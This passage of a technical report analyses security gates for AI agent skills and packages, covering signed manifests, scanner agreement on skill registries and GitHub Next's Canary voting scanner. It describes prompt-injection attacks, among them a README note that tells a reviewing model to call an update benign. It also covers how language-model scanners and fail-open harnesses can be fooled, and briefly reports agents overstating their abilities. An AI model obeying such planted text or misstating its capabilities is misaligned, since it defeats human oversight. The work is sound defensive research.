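Rosie's identity fields are good. It saves each commit digest in a lockfile that the user keeps with the project's source code, so a human reviewer can see when an installed item changes. If a publisher moves an existing version label to different code, Rosie reports `tag_rewritten` with the old and new digests. Astro doesn't block the update, since the publisher may have had a good reason, such as a security fix.

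The rest of the format relies on the agent's judgement. The instructions around the JSON work like delimiters around untrusted text in a prompt and have the same weakness, and the agent that reads the report is the one that will later use the skill. Rosie also prints the report only after it has written the files to the project. To act as a gate, the report would have to come before installation and go to a reviewer with fewer permissions. Astro doesn't search for typical injection phrases because it thinks such searches miss too many injections and raise too many false alarms. It argues that an agent reading the changes does better, but its documentation reports no tests of that claim.

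Astro reduces what an attacker can hide. Rosie removes comments from reference documents, because a person looking at the formatted page can't see them but a model can. It leaves comments in skills, because that text is meant for agents, and in code examples, on the assumption that the agent will treat those as code. In both reference documents and skills, it removes invisible characters and characters that reverse the displayed order of text. Some of these characters have legitimate uses in a Markdown document, although Astro sees none. Persian spelling uses one that Rosie removes, and many emoji contain another. Removing characters also changes the file's bytes, so a gate that does this needs to record the file's digest before and after.

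### What existing formats can establish

Several existing record formats cover part of the field list, so a gate's designers don't have to invent all of their own. None of these formats can show that an artifact is harmless.

| Format | What an accurate record can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials (SPDX, CycloneDX) | which components the producer listed | whether the list is complete and the components are safe |
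| SARIF | what a scanner reported, and where | whether the scanner read everything and was right |
| in-toto attestation | who made a statement about which digest | whether the statement is true |
| SLSA provenance | which system built the artifact, and from what | whether the source material was harmless |
| Verification Summary Attestation | that a named verifier applied a policy, and the result | whether the policy was good enough |
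| AgentHub evidence record | how someone ran a test, and what came out | how the agent behaves outside the test |
| Skill card | what the author declares | whether the declaration is accurate |

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program, and its two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. It is most useful when a component is found to be dangerous and users need to know whether they have it. In the Cline release, the postinstall line ran a command to fetch openclaw, so the package's list of dependencies didn't change. An inventory made from that list alone would have missed openclaw.

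SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, is for findings. OASIS, the organisation that publishes it, designed it so that developers could combine results from different tools. A copy of the schema on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists six kinds of result: pass, fail, open, review, notApplicable and informational. "Open" means the tool couldn't settle the question, so it suits an unknown result. If a tool leaves the kind out, it defaults to "fail", which is safe.

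SARIF records a result's severity separately from its kind. The severity levels are note, warning and error. A fourth level, "none", applies to any result that is not a failure, according to the documentation for one SARIF library (pkg.go.dev, 2021). A gate that checks only severity could therefore treat an unresolved result as harmless.

SARIF makes an artifact's hashes optional, according to pkg.go.dev's documentation for another library, so a valid report can describe findings without identifying the exact bytes they apply to. The format also has an optional field for the artifact's contents. A gate should require the hashes and keep the contents out of anything an agent reads. OASIS's (2023) corrections discourage file addresses that contain "..", which is used in path traversal.

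An in-toto attestation is a general container for signed claims. It has a subject, identified by name and digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines two predicates useful here. Its provenance predicate describes an artifact's build, including the build system, settings and dependencies. A rule requiring provenance from the project's usual build system could block a package that a thief uploads by hand with a stolen token. But if an attacker plants files in the build system's cache, as Khan showed was possible at Cline, the system could issue genuine provenance for a malicious package.

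The other predicate, the Verification Summary Attestation, is the closest match to the disposition part of a manifest. It records the verifier, the time, the policy, the evidence used and the result. According to SLSA's list of changes, version 1.1 added details about the verifier and recommends including a digest of the policy. The schema for that version has a field for the version of each verifier component. The verifier details and policy digest help a later reader work out which rules applied.

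The attestation's result can only be PASSED or FAILED, so a gate has to record an unknown result as FAILED and note the distinction in its own manifest. The gate could add a field to the attestation for incomplete coverage, but programs that read the attestation must ignore fields they don't recognise, so they would read PASSED without the qualification. SLSA's levels rate how well the build process resists tampering, so a malicious author with a well-protected build system can get a high level.

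The format also works for other policies. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes how the company's tool Macaron issues these attestations for user-written rules, leaving the list of SLSA levels empty. Macaron includes the policy itself in the attestation, which is convenient for an auditor. Its template identifies the software by package address but has no digest, so a gate using the template would have to add one to tie the result to particular bytes.

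AgentHub's evidence records link a claim about an agent to a test. Each record contains the agent's version and manifest digest, the test method, the inputs and the outputs, and may include attestations. Other people can repeat the test, so the record is better evidence than a description. Pautsch and colleagues had mixed results when they used agents' accounts of themselves to match 24 requests to eight agents. A text search alone put the right agent first for 83.33% of the requests. After they added interviews with the agents, the share fell to an average of 73.61%. They also noticed agents overstating their abilities, and plan further tests for this. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to be wary of self-descriptions.

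A skill card is mostly the author's own description of the skill. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* asks for an owner, licence, use case, dependencies, known risks and type of output. The template's credentials field can be "Not Specified", and a gate should treat that value as unknown. The author describes the risks in ordinary sentences, and NVIDIA asks for specific ones, such as which data the skill sends to which service, which gives a scanner claims to compare with the code. NVIDIA considers a card complete when a reviewer can understand the skill without reading its source code first, but a reviewer who reads only the card is relying on the author's description.

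*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes the same point about model cards, the older documents on which skill cards build. It calls a model card a disclosure, not a verifiable credential, because nothing in the card proves that the model in use matches the description. In NVIDIA's announcement of its verified skills, the agent loads the skill card along with the skill, which NVIDIA claims removes the need for a manual audit at each installation. Software can generate the card's required fields automatically, with a human check afterwards. If a skill's author is unknown, its card is untrusted text too and should go through the gate with everything else.

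### Signatures and append-only logs

A manifest is only useful if the agent and the investigators can tell that nobody changed it after the review. The gate can sign it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes a "hold" to a "release", the check fails. The scanners and the consuming agent must not have access to the private key, because a compromised scanner with the key could sign its own version of the record.

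Signing a manifest requires a fixed way of writing its data, because two JSON files with the same fields in a different order can have different digests. AgentHub therefore converts each manifest to a standard form, computes its digest and stores the manifest under that digest. Signatures can then refer to the digest, and any change to the manifest's contents produces a new record.

NVIDIA signs each skill folder with a separate signature file that, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, covers everything else in the folder by default. Strict verification fails if someone adds a file later. The `--ignore-unsigned-files` option turns this protection off, and NVIDIA advises against using it in production without a documented reason. Yet both example commands in NVIDIA's announcement include the option, so a user who copies either one could accept a folder to which an attacker has added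 a script.

A valid signature can also cover files that the security scanner never read. NVIDIA's signing instructions call for a scan of the complete folder before signing, but its *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes a scan that leaves out evaluation files and certain other folders, followed by a signature over the whole directory. A manifest therefore needs separate fields for what each scanner examined and what the signature covers.

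A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed those exact bytes, not that the statement is true. If the README note causes a scanner to report "not found" incorrectly, the gate will sign that result, and the signature will be valid. Anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures. NVIDIA acknowledges in its instructions that signing doesn't prove a skill is safe.

A gate can at least limit which claims it accepts from whom. SLSA requires programs that read an attestation to accept only specific pairs of signer and verifier, so a key that is valid for one verifier's results can't vouch for another's. Koch applies the same idea to individual claims:

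trusted claims = claims made ∩ claims this source may make

In the example, C1 is allowed to report on installation scripts. If it also reports that the README contains no manipulation, that finding falls outside the overlap. In Koch's strict version, the gate rejects the entire result, because a scanner that reports on things outside its role may be faulty or compromised. Koch has a reference implementation with tests of its rules, but no evidence yet that the rules reduce errors in real use.

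Signatures don't protect the order or completeness of the history. Someone with access to the storage could delete a signed "hold" and leave only a later signed "release". An append-only log makes this harder because the gate adds each decision as a new entry and never edits an old one. To detect tampering, it can include the digest of the previous entry in each new one. With H for the digest function and hₙ for the digest after entry n:

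hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

Changing or removing an old entry changes every later digest. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so someone outside the gate has to keep a copy of the latest digest. Public services called transparency logs do this for software signatures by letting anyone monitor the log.

AgentHub keeps the status of each agent version in a log like this. A version can be active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and each change has a time and a reason. When someone asks for an agent, the registry must not return a retired or revoked version. Similarly, if a scanner later flags a released artifact, a gate should record a new disposition and leave the original release in the log. Investigators can then work out which agents received the artifact before the change. The log can't show whether the first decision was correct, and it has no record of artifacts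 that bypassed the gate.

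## What conventional scanners detect, how often they agree and how often they are right

Most entries in a manifest come from scanners, so scanners' mistakes end up in the manifest. A conventional scanner compares an artifact with known malware, searches its code and text for dangerous patterns, combines such a search with a language model, or runs the artifact and monitors its behavior. The best measurements of scanner accuracy come from agent skills. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, runs several scanners over almost everything it lists and publishes the results, so researchers can compare the scanners on the same tens of thousands of skills.

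### Signatures and reputation

A signature is a pattern of bytes that analysts have extracted from a known harmful file. Reputation is what others have already reported about a file or web address. The online service VirusTotal uses both. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), it submits a file to about 70 antivirus engines and address-rating services, then returns each engine's result and the share of engines that raised an alarm. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that VirusTotal gives no verdict of its own, so users have to decide how many alarms are enough.

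This method works well for malware that someone has already caught, but badly for new files and worse for text. In the hypothetical package update, the README note would almost certainly pass, since it contains no malicious code and no engine has scanned it before. The line in the real Cline release would probably have passed too, because the program it installed was legitimate software.

A gate can query VirusTotal with a file's digest instead of the file, which keeps the contents private. The answer is only useful if someone else has already submitted an identical file, and an attacker can avoid a match by changing one byte.

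### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code and text without running anything. The simplest kind searches for strings, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately. A more careful scanner parses the code into a syntax tree, which shows whether a dangerous function is really called or only appears in a comment. Taint tracking goes further and follows data through the program. It marks values from sensitive places (sources), follows them from one variable to the next, and reports any that reach a place where they could do harm (a sink). Take these two lines of Python:

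```
key = os.environ["WEATHER_KEY"]
requests.post(server, data={"key": key})
```

The first line is a source because it reads a credential from the program's environment, and the second is a sink because it sends that credential over the network. A taint tracker would report the connection even if a hundred lines separated the two.

The report would be accurate, but the code may be fine. Sending the key to `server` is a normal login if the server belongs to the weather service that issued the key, and theft if it belongs to a stranger. The code is the same in both cases, and a static rule usually has no information about who owns the server or what the user expects.

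ClawHub's static scanner most often reported dangerous execution (1,428 skills), access to credentials in the environment (1,298) and secrets written directly into files (1,219). It also reported prompt-injection instructions in 433 skills. A rule that detects such instructions depends on their wording, so an attacker can evade it by rephrasing them, and a security guide that quotes a typical attack can trigger it.

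### SkillSpector, a hybrid scanner

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is an open-source scanner for agent skills that combines static analysis with a language model. In May 2026 it had 64 patterns in 16 categories, including hidden instructions and permissions a skill uses without declaring.

The static stage reads every file. It searches for patterns, parses code, tracks data, and looks up the skill's dependencies in OSV, a public database of known vulnerabilities. In the optional second stage, a language model considers context and intent, removes findings it judges to be false alarms, and explains the rest. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends the model for problems that require comparing what a skill claims to do with what its code appears to do, and for vague triggers, which could make an agent load a skill at the wrong time.

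SkillSpector then adds up the findings:

score = 50 × critical + 25 × high + 10 × medium + 5 × low

If the skill contains executable scripts, the program multiplies the result by 1.3. A score of 20 or less means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install".

NVIDIA's sample report covers an imaginary credential-stealing skill, whose script collects environment variables and sends them to an outside server. The report lists two high-severity findings and a score of 78, although the formula gives (25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65. NVIDIA's list of patterns rates the second finding as medium, which would reduce the score to (25 + 10) × 1.3 = 45.5 and change the recommendation from "do not install" to "caution". The sample may be out of date, but it is a good reason for a manifest to keep individual findings as well as the total.

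NVIDIA puts the two-stage version's precision (the share of its findings that are correct) at about 87%, but the documentation doesn't explain the measurement method. The second stage is also risky because it lets a model delete findings after reading text that an attacker may have written to influence it. NVIDIA has added protection against such manipulation to the model's prompt, which is another form of fencing, but a gate should still store the static findings before the model filters them.

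According to NVIDIA, SkillSpector can't examine text inside images, compiled or encrypted code, or behaviour at run time. It may also miss patterns in languages other than English. Its vulnerability lookup needs a network connection and otherwise falls back on a small built-in list. An isolated scanner would always use that list unless the gate supplied a local copy of the vulnerability database. The manifest should record whether the scanner used the list or the database.

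### Running the artifact in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated, disposable machine. The tester fills it with fake files and credentials, runs the artifact, and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it tries to contact. For a skill, the sandbox also needs an agent with a task, since instructions have no effect until an agent follows them. Testing an artifact this way doesn't break the rule against running code at intake, provided the sandbox is separate from the intake process and holds nothing worth stealing.

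The method records effects however the author wrote the code, but only those that occur during the test. A script may wait a week, check whether it is on a particular company's network, or act only when the user asks for something the tester didn't try. A clean run also covers only one setup because, as Xiong and Zhang note, the same skill can have different powers on different machines, depending on the tools and permissions its agent has there.

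Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate way to assess a skill, but hard to scale to a whole registry. ClawHub doesn't do it. In *Supplychainsentinel* (2026), ClawHub reviews the files, metadata and static signals of a skill for monitoring suppliers, without running anything. The review found that the skill asks for broad business credentials and describes creating purchase orders without clear approval. Finding out whether an agent would place such orders would require a sandbox test.

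*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) found that verdicts from static scans were unreliable against deliberately disguised skills, and that a behaviour-based check was more reliable.

For the two additions in the hypothetical package update, one would expect roughly these results:

| Method | Installation script | README note |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and reputation | a finding only if the script is known malware | no finding |
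| Static analysis | a finding, but no judgement on whether the package needs the script | a finding if the wording matches a rule |
| Static analysis with a language model | a comparison with the package's stated purpose | the model may recognise the manipulation or follow it |
| Sandbox | a record of what the script did during the test | no visible effect unless the test includes an AI reviewer |

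### How often scanners agree

Koc and colleagues examined 67,453 public skills on ClawHub, using the latest version of each as of May 31, 2026. Each skill had been sent to three scanners: VirusTotal, the registry's static scanner and SkillSpector. About 98% of the skills had results from each scanner. All six authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, so they were studying their own organisations' tools, but they published the data for others to check.

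SkillSpector flagged 48.71% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.75% and the static scanner 6.57%. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills, were flagged by all three.

The paper uses two measures of agreement for each pair of scanners. The Jaccard index is the number of skills that both flagged, divided by the number that either flagged. For the static scanner and SkillSpector, this is 3,511 / 33,779, or about 0.104, the highest value of any pair. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

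κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The same two scanners gave the same answer for 55.1% of skills. If they had flagged skills at random, but at the same rates, they would have agreed on 51.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.551 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or about 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The other pairs scored lower.

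These figures make the scanners look slightly more at odds than they are. SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as the static scanner, so their Jaccard index couldn't have exceeded 0.135 even if SkillSpector had flagged everything the static scanner did. It flagged 79% of those skills. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills flagged by only one scanner, largely because it flags so many. VirusTotal and the static scanner are better evidence of disagreement, because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434, but had only 586 in common.

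Scanners also disagreed on skills from another registry, Skills.sh. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 of these skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five. Across the two registries, individual scanners flagged between 3.79% and 41.93% of skills.

The results for a single scanner also change over time. In data from March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 36.20% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. By the end of May, Koc and colleagues put the figure at 8.0%. The registry grew a great deal in between, and the engines or the threshold for a flag may also have changed. Anyone who based a gate's rules on the March figure would have had to revise them within three months.

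Koc and colleagues also count a missing, outdated or failed result as "not flagged". For VirusTotal, this affects 1,813 skills. It makes little difference to a study of agreement, but a gate would have to record these results as unknown.

### Opposite results for suspicious and malicious skills

After the three scanners have run, a program called ClawScan gives each skill a final verdict. It uses a language model that considers the scanners' results together with information about the skill's origin and the registry's moderation record. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. It covers unclear descriptions and excessive permissions as well as signs of an attack. This table gives the share of skills with each verdict that a scanner had flagged:

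| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static scanner | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. It was more likely to flag a clean skill than a malicious one. VirusTotal's results were almost the reverse. A gate using only SkillSpector would have released 192 of the malicious skills, and one using only VirusTotal would have released 22,276 of the suspicious ones.

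Koc and colleagues explain this by what the tools inspect. VirusTotal's engines look for malware in the bundled files, while SkillSpector concentrates on a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. That is plausible, although NVIDIA's description of SkillSpector includes a search of all files for malware signatures. ClawHub's version apparently inspected less of the bundled code, so a scanner's name alone isn't enough to tell what it checked.

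The names of the categories can mislead. SkillSpector reported possible data exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, in 3.9% of suspicious skills (996) and 2.9% of clean ones (1,196), so the finding does little to separate the two groups. An email summariser that sends its summaries to a channel chosen by the user can trigger it. Findings of dangerous code execution separate the groups much better, appearing in 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones.

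One skill with a clean verdict, scald/granola, openly describes what it does, which is to copy the user's meeting notes to local files through an existing login. SkillSpector gave it the maximum score of 100, which means "do not install" on NVIDIA's scale. Koc and colleagues treat the score as advice about what the user is accepting, and say that SkillSpector's findings alone shouldn't block an installation. ClawScan gave pkiv/browse a malicious verdict because it promotes ways around bot detection. That could harm websites without harming the person who installs the skill, so "malicious" in this table doesn't always mean malware.

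The table can't show which scanner was right, because the verdicts are automated too. A version of GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of them. Koc and colleagues call them "silver" labels, meaning useful but not confirmed by a person, and warn that another model might separate clean from suspicious differently. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so when it agrees with ClawScan, both may be making similar mistakes.

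A more direct problem is that ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it produces a verdict. VirusTotal may have flagged 72.8% of the malicious skills because it is good at finding them, or because ClawScan tends to label a skill malicious when VirusTotal flags it. We can't tell which from the verdicts. The figures on disagreement between scanners avoid this problem because they don't use ClawScan's verdicts.

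### Scanners compared with human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang studied the same registry three weeks later and had people check a sample. They recorded 65,175 listings on June 22, 2026, of which 61,990 had a usable result from all three scanners: VirusTotal, a static scanner and one based on a language model. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 listings, and all three flagged only 446. This confirms the earlier pattern, but the two studies are hardly independent, since most of the skills and at least some of the scanners were the same.

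The human check covered far fewer skills. Xiong and Zhang kept only listings that matched an archived copy in version, file size and digest, so that people would judge the same files the scanners had read. This left 276 skills, 122 with at least one flag and 154 with none. They drew 180 at random within groups, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, and made sure to include rare combinations of flags.

Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, labelled all 180 skills independently and without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. They flagged 69 skills and cleared 111. A flag meant that there was a specific reason for human review, such as a risk to privacy or money, not that the skill was malicious. The annotators didn't flag a skill just for having sensitive powers if it disclosed them and had adequate safeguards.

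Xiong and Zhang weighted the sample to represent all 276 skills and calculated three rates:

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Sensitivity is the share of skills needing review that the scanner flagged. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false negative rate, measured here on skills that need review rather than skills that are harmful. The static scanner missed about 78% of the skills that the annotators thought needed review, and even the language model missed 39%. Specificity is the share of acceptable skills that the scanner did not flag, and subtracting it from 100% gives the false positive rate. About half of VirusTotal's flags were on skills that the annotators considered acceptable.

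Many of the annotators' concerns were probably about things like excessive permissions or unclear descriptions, which antivirus engines don't look for. VirusTotal's low sensitivity here therefore doesn't mean that it misses three-quarters of malware. The study doesn't measure how well any of these scanners detects deliberate attacks.

The annotators thought 24.16% (weighted) of the skills that no scanner had flagged needed review, or about 37 of the 154. A gate that released every skill with three clean results would have released those too.

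These rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed review. If no scanner flagged 37 of them, then at least one of the three scanners flagged the other 70, for a combined sensitivity of about 65%. The language model alone caught about 65 skills, or 61%. Adding the other two scanners caught four or five more but also produced about 20 more false alarms, which raised the false positive rate from 19% to about 31%.

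Koc and colleagues take the disagreement between scanners as evidence that they detect different dangers, so a registry needs several. Xiong and Zhang reply that scanners can disagree because they cover different problems or because they make different mistakes, and that low overlap alone doesn't show which. In their small pool, the extra scanners contributed mostly mistakes. But hardly any of the registry's flags were outright malicious verdicts, and VirusTotal should help most with known malware. A gate probably still benefits from running both kinds of scanner, as long as its rules don't treat an antivirus result as evidence about permissions, or a clean result from one kind as confirmation of the other.

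All these rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the language model's sensitivity runs from 52.86% to 70.17%, and the static scanner's precision could be anywhere from about 57% to 92%. The pool is less than half a percent of the listings and contains only skills that hadn't changed since the archive stopped in March. These may differ from newer or more actively maintained skills.

### False alarms on legitimate skills

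Many skills that scanners flag look ordinary when someone examines the project they belong to. Holzbauer and colleagues tested this with skills hosted on GitHub. They randomly sampled 3,000 cases in which two scanners, one made by Cisco and one the team had built on GPT-5.3, had raised serious alarms. Some downloads failed, which left 2,887 pairs of a skill and its repository.

For each of the 2,887 cases, a language model read parts of the skill, the README and up to three other files, then judged whether the skill's purpose fitted the project and whether the repository itself looked malicious. After the team combined these judgments with information about the project's age and activity, only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

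The 15 are cases in which the skill fits its repository and the repository looks suspicious, so a harmful skill slipped into an honest project might not count. Two researchers checked a random sample of 20 repositories by hand, and both judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. With so few cases, that result wouldn't be surprising even if one in ten flagged repositories were bad. The study also provides no evidence about skills that the scanners missed.

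A stranger usually wrote the surrounding project too, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a capable attacker could build a convincing repository around a malicious skill. A gate can use context to rank findings for human review, but a plausible README shouldn't cancel a finding. Cost is not much of an obstacle, at about one cent per skill.

This result seems to conflict with that of Xiong and Zhang, whose annotators agreed with more than half of all flags. Much of the difference comes from whether annotators are asked if a skill needs review or if its repository shows malicious intent. A legitimate skill that handles passwords carelessly can need review even though its repository shows no such intent.

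Large bundles cause more false alarms because each additional item is another chance to trigger a rule. In the Skills.sh data, 19.29% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.89% of repositories contained a flagged skill. A gate that holds an entire package because of a finding in one file will likewise raise more false alarms on larger packages.

Some false alarms result from how a rule works. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers and publishes the results of its security scans. The August report contains 988 findings, 34 of them critical. Three rules account for 28 of the critical findings, and all three apply when the same package reads an environment variable and uses the network. A skill that reads a credential from an environment variable to log in to its own service does both, as in the weather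 example. Eight of the 11 skills with a critical finding name such a credential in their descriptions.

The library's maintainers reviewed an earlier report, from July, and concluded that none of its 33 critical findings was a real problem. They were judging their own library, but anyone can repeat the check because the skills and scan results are public. They have not yet reviewed the August findings. The rules still have some use, since stolen credentials leave a computer in the same way. SkillSpector has a similar rule with critical severity. Under NVIDIA's formula, one such finding in a skill with scripts gives a score of 65 and a recommendation not to install the skill.

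Another 449 of the 988 findings concern combinations of skills. The most common rule behind them flags two skills with complementary descriptions, because one might collect data and the other send it out. Large libraries contain many such pairs, and one finding lists nearly every skill that reads data as a possible link in a chain of this kind.

Workloft, a small company, reports a similar experience with its own tools in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026). Alfred and Bob ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, without the language model or a network connection. The scan produced 276 high or critical findings, not counting 5,174 from a single rule that fired on every bundled npm dependency in two plugins. They read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, including four about older skills that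 told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 (97.5%) were false alarms. Some came from skills that quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent about it, and others from security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block.

Workloft also planted ten malicious skills, and SkillSpector blocked nine. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and Workloft wrote the attacks itself. The report covers one company's tools, with the scanner's second stage turned off, so it doesn't refute NVIDIA's figure of 87% precision. In a collection with no malicious skills, any skill the scanner flags as malicious is a false positive, however good the scanner is.

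The company now runs the scan every night and sends an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed. A gate can safely skip reviewed findings in this way only if each review is tied to a particular digest. Otherwise, a finding dismissed as a false alarm in one version of a file could be ignored in a new version.

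## Language models as restricted scanners

Unlike a scanner that matches fixed patterns, a language model can recognise the manipulation in the README note from its meaning. But to do so it has to read the note, which contains instructions for whatever model reads it. A scanner built on a language model is therefore vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation as the agent it is supposed to protect.

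Telling the model to treat the artifact as data doesn't solve this. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a skill scanner that gives the model this instruction and adds fixed checks for common injection patterns. The paper acknowledges that neither measure establishes how well the scanner resists attacks written for it, and leaves that test to future work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two more elaborate defenses of this kind. One marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both could stop nearly all of a fixed set of known attacks but failed against nearly all attacks adapted to them.

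A designer should therefore assume that the model will sometimes obey the artifact, and limit what can happen when it does.

### What the restrictions prevent

The most important restriction is giving the model no tools. The program around it sends it text and receives text back, so a model that follows the README note still can't run a script, open a file or contact a server. The program needs a key to call the model provider, but the model can't use that key.

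The model should also review each artifact in a new, empty conversation. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planted instruction can outlast its source. In the test, a tool on one web page returned text telling an agent to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Removing the tool when the agent left the page reduced this only to 70%, because the instruction was still in the agent's conversation history. Withdrawing trust from the leftover text as well reduced it to 0%. If a scanner reviewed a hundred packages in one conversation, the first package could similarly influence the verdict on the other ninety-nine.

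A language model used as a scanner should answer a narrow question, such as "Does this text try to steer the program that reads it?" The answer is yes or no, and a tester can compare the model's answers with labelled examples. An open request to review the update produces a report that somebody has to read and that may contain the attacker's words. Each narrow question covers only one kind of harm, so the gate needs several.

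The model then chooses from a short list of permitted answers. Ordinary code checks the reply against the list and treats anything else as invalid, including a permitted word followed by an explanation. If the list has two words, a fooled model can pass on one bit of information.

This only helps if the code handles invalid replies correctly. Evron examined 12 open-source tools that use language models to look for code vulnerabilities in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026). Three of them turn an unreadable reply into a clean result. Rivian's ai-sast treats a reply as safe if it doesn't begin with "TRUE", iris converts a reply it can't parse into an empty result, and RepoAudit records no finding when the answer doesn't match the expected pattern. An attacker would only have to confuse the model to get a clean result from any of these tools. Evron recommends recording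 errors, timeouts and unreadable replies as "not analyzed", which corresponds to "unknown" in the manifest.

Coverage means less for a language model than for other scanners. The gate can count the bytes it sent to the model, but it can't measure how much weight the model gave to line 900 of a long file.

### Canary's four parts

GitHub Next's Canary combines most of these restrictions. It consists of a harm policy, an optional pre-check, a set of detectors and a coordinator.

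The harm policy is a small structured record that defines the harm, describes the input, lists signals for the pre-check and gives guidance to the detectors. It also sets the answer format, a single field called `verdict` that can be "harmful" or "harmless". A developer can look for another kind of harm by writing another policy, without changing the program.

The pre-check is a lightweight first pass for obvious cases. It can block an artifact but can't clear one. GitHub Next found regular expressions (fixed text patterns) too brittle and prone to false alarms for this job, and is experimenting with a small model trained specifically for it.

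The standard setup has three detectors, each a fairly cheap language model. Each detector receives the untrusted input and the question from the policy. It has no tools and writes no report.

The coordinator is the trusted part of the system. It records the input, loads the policy, runs the pre-check if it is enabled, calls the detectors, validates their answers and counts the votes. Two matching votes out of three decide the outcome, and the coordinator blocks the input if no two valid votes match.

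| Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | harmful | allow |
| harmful | harmful | harmless | block |
| harmful | harmless | malformed | block |
| harmless | malformed | missing | block |
| harmless | harmless | malformed | unclear |

The last row is unclear because two rules in GitHub Next's description conflict. Two "harmless" votes allow the input, but a malformed answer counts as a failure of the gate. Holding the artifact is safer, since something in it may have caused the malformed answer. The first row is also debatable, because the artifact goes through although one detector flagged it. Whether two votes are enough depends largely on how often the models make the same mistakes.

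### Two policies for one update

GitHub Next applies two policies to its invented package update. Under the prompt-injection policy, only the README note matters, because the postinstall line doesn't try to influence a reader. Alarming subject matter doesn't violate the policy either, so a guide that explains prompt injection should pass.

The malicious-package policy covers code that runs automatically, access to credentials, shell commands, downloads of further code, and disguised or encoded content. The relevant line under this policy is the postinstall entry in package.json. The README's statement that the change is safe is irrelevant to the policy.

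Asking only whether the update is harmful would mix these two judgements, although either harm can occur without the other. A gate meant to catch both has to run Canary once per policy, with up to six detector calls, and release the update only if it passes both times.

The note contains an instruction to call the package benign. A detector that followed it literally would answer "benign", which the coordinator would reject only because the note happens to use a word that isn't a permitted value. GitHub Next has published the permitted values, so an attacker who knew them could ask for the right one.

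The malicious-package detectors also read the note if they receive the whole update, and it may cause them not to report the script. The gate could give them only package.json and setup.js and send the README to the prompt-injection detectors. This would help against a note in the README, though an attacker could put the same text in a code comment.

The malicious-package detectors need setup.js even though the update doesn't change it. If the gate sent only the changed lines, the detectors would receive the change that makes npm run the script, but not the script itself.

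### Canary's test results

In June 2026, GitHub Next tested Canary on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The inputs included 400 changes to Python packages, 200 harmful and 200 harmless. The harmful changes came from Datadog's *malicious software packages dataset*, in which a person has examined every package, and the harmless ones were differences between versions of ordinary PyPI packages.

The other 190 inputs were conversations involving AI models. The harmful 95 contained prompt injections from a public competition. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to get AI agents to do something harmful and conceal it, 8,648 of which succeeded. GitHub Next made the harmless 95 by removing the injections from the conversations.

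It published results for three setups:

| Setup | Missed harmful inputs | False alarms | Tokens | Cost weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 (1.0%) | 0 | 18.79 million | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 mini | 4 (1.4%) | 0 | 31.27 million | 12.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5 mini | 4 (1.4%) | 3 (1.0%) | 29.89 million | 6.66 |

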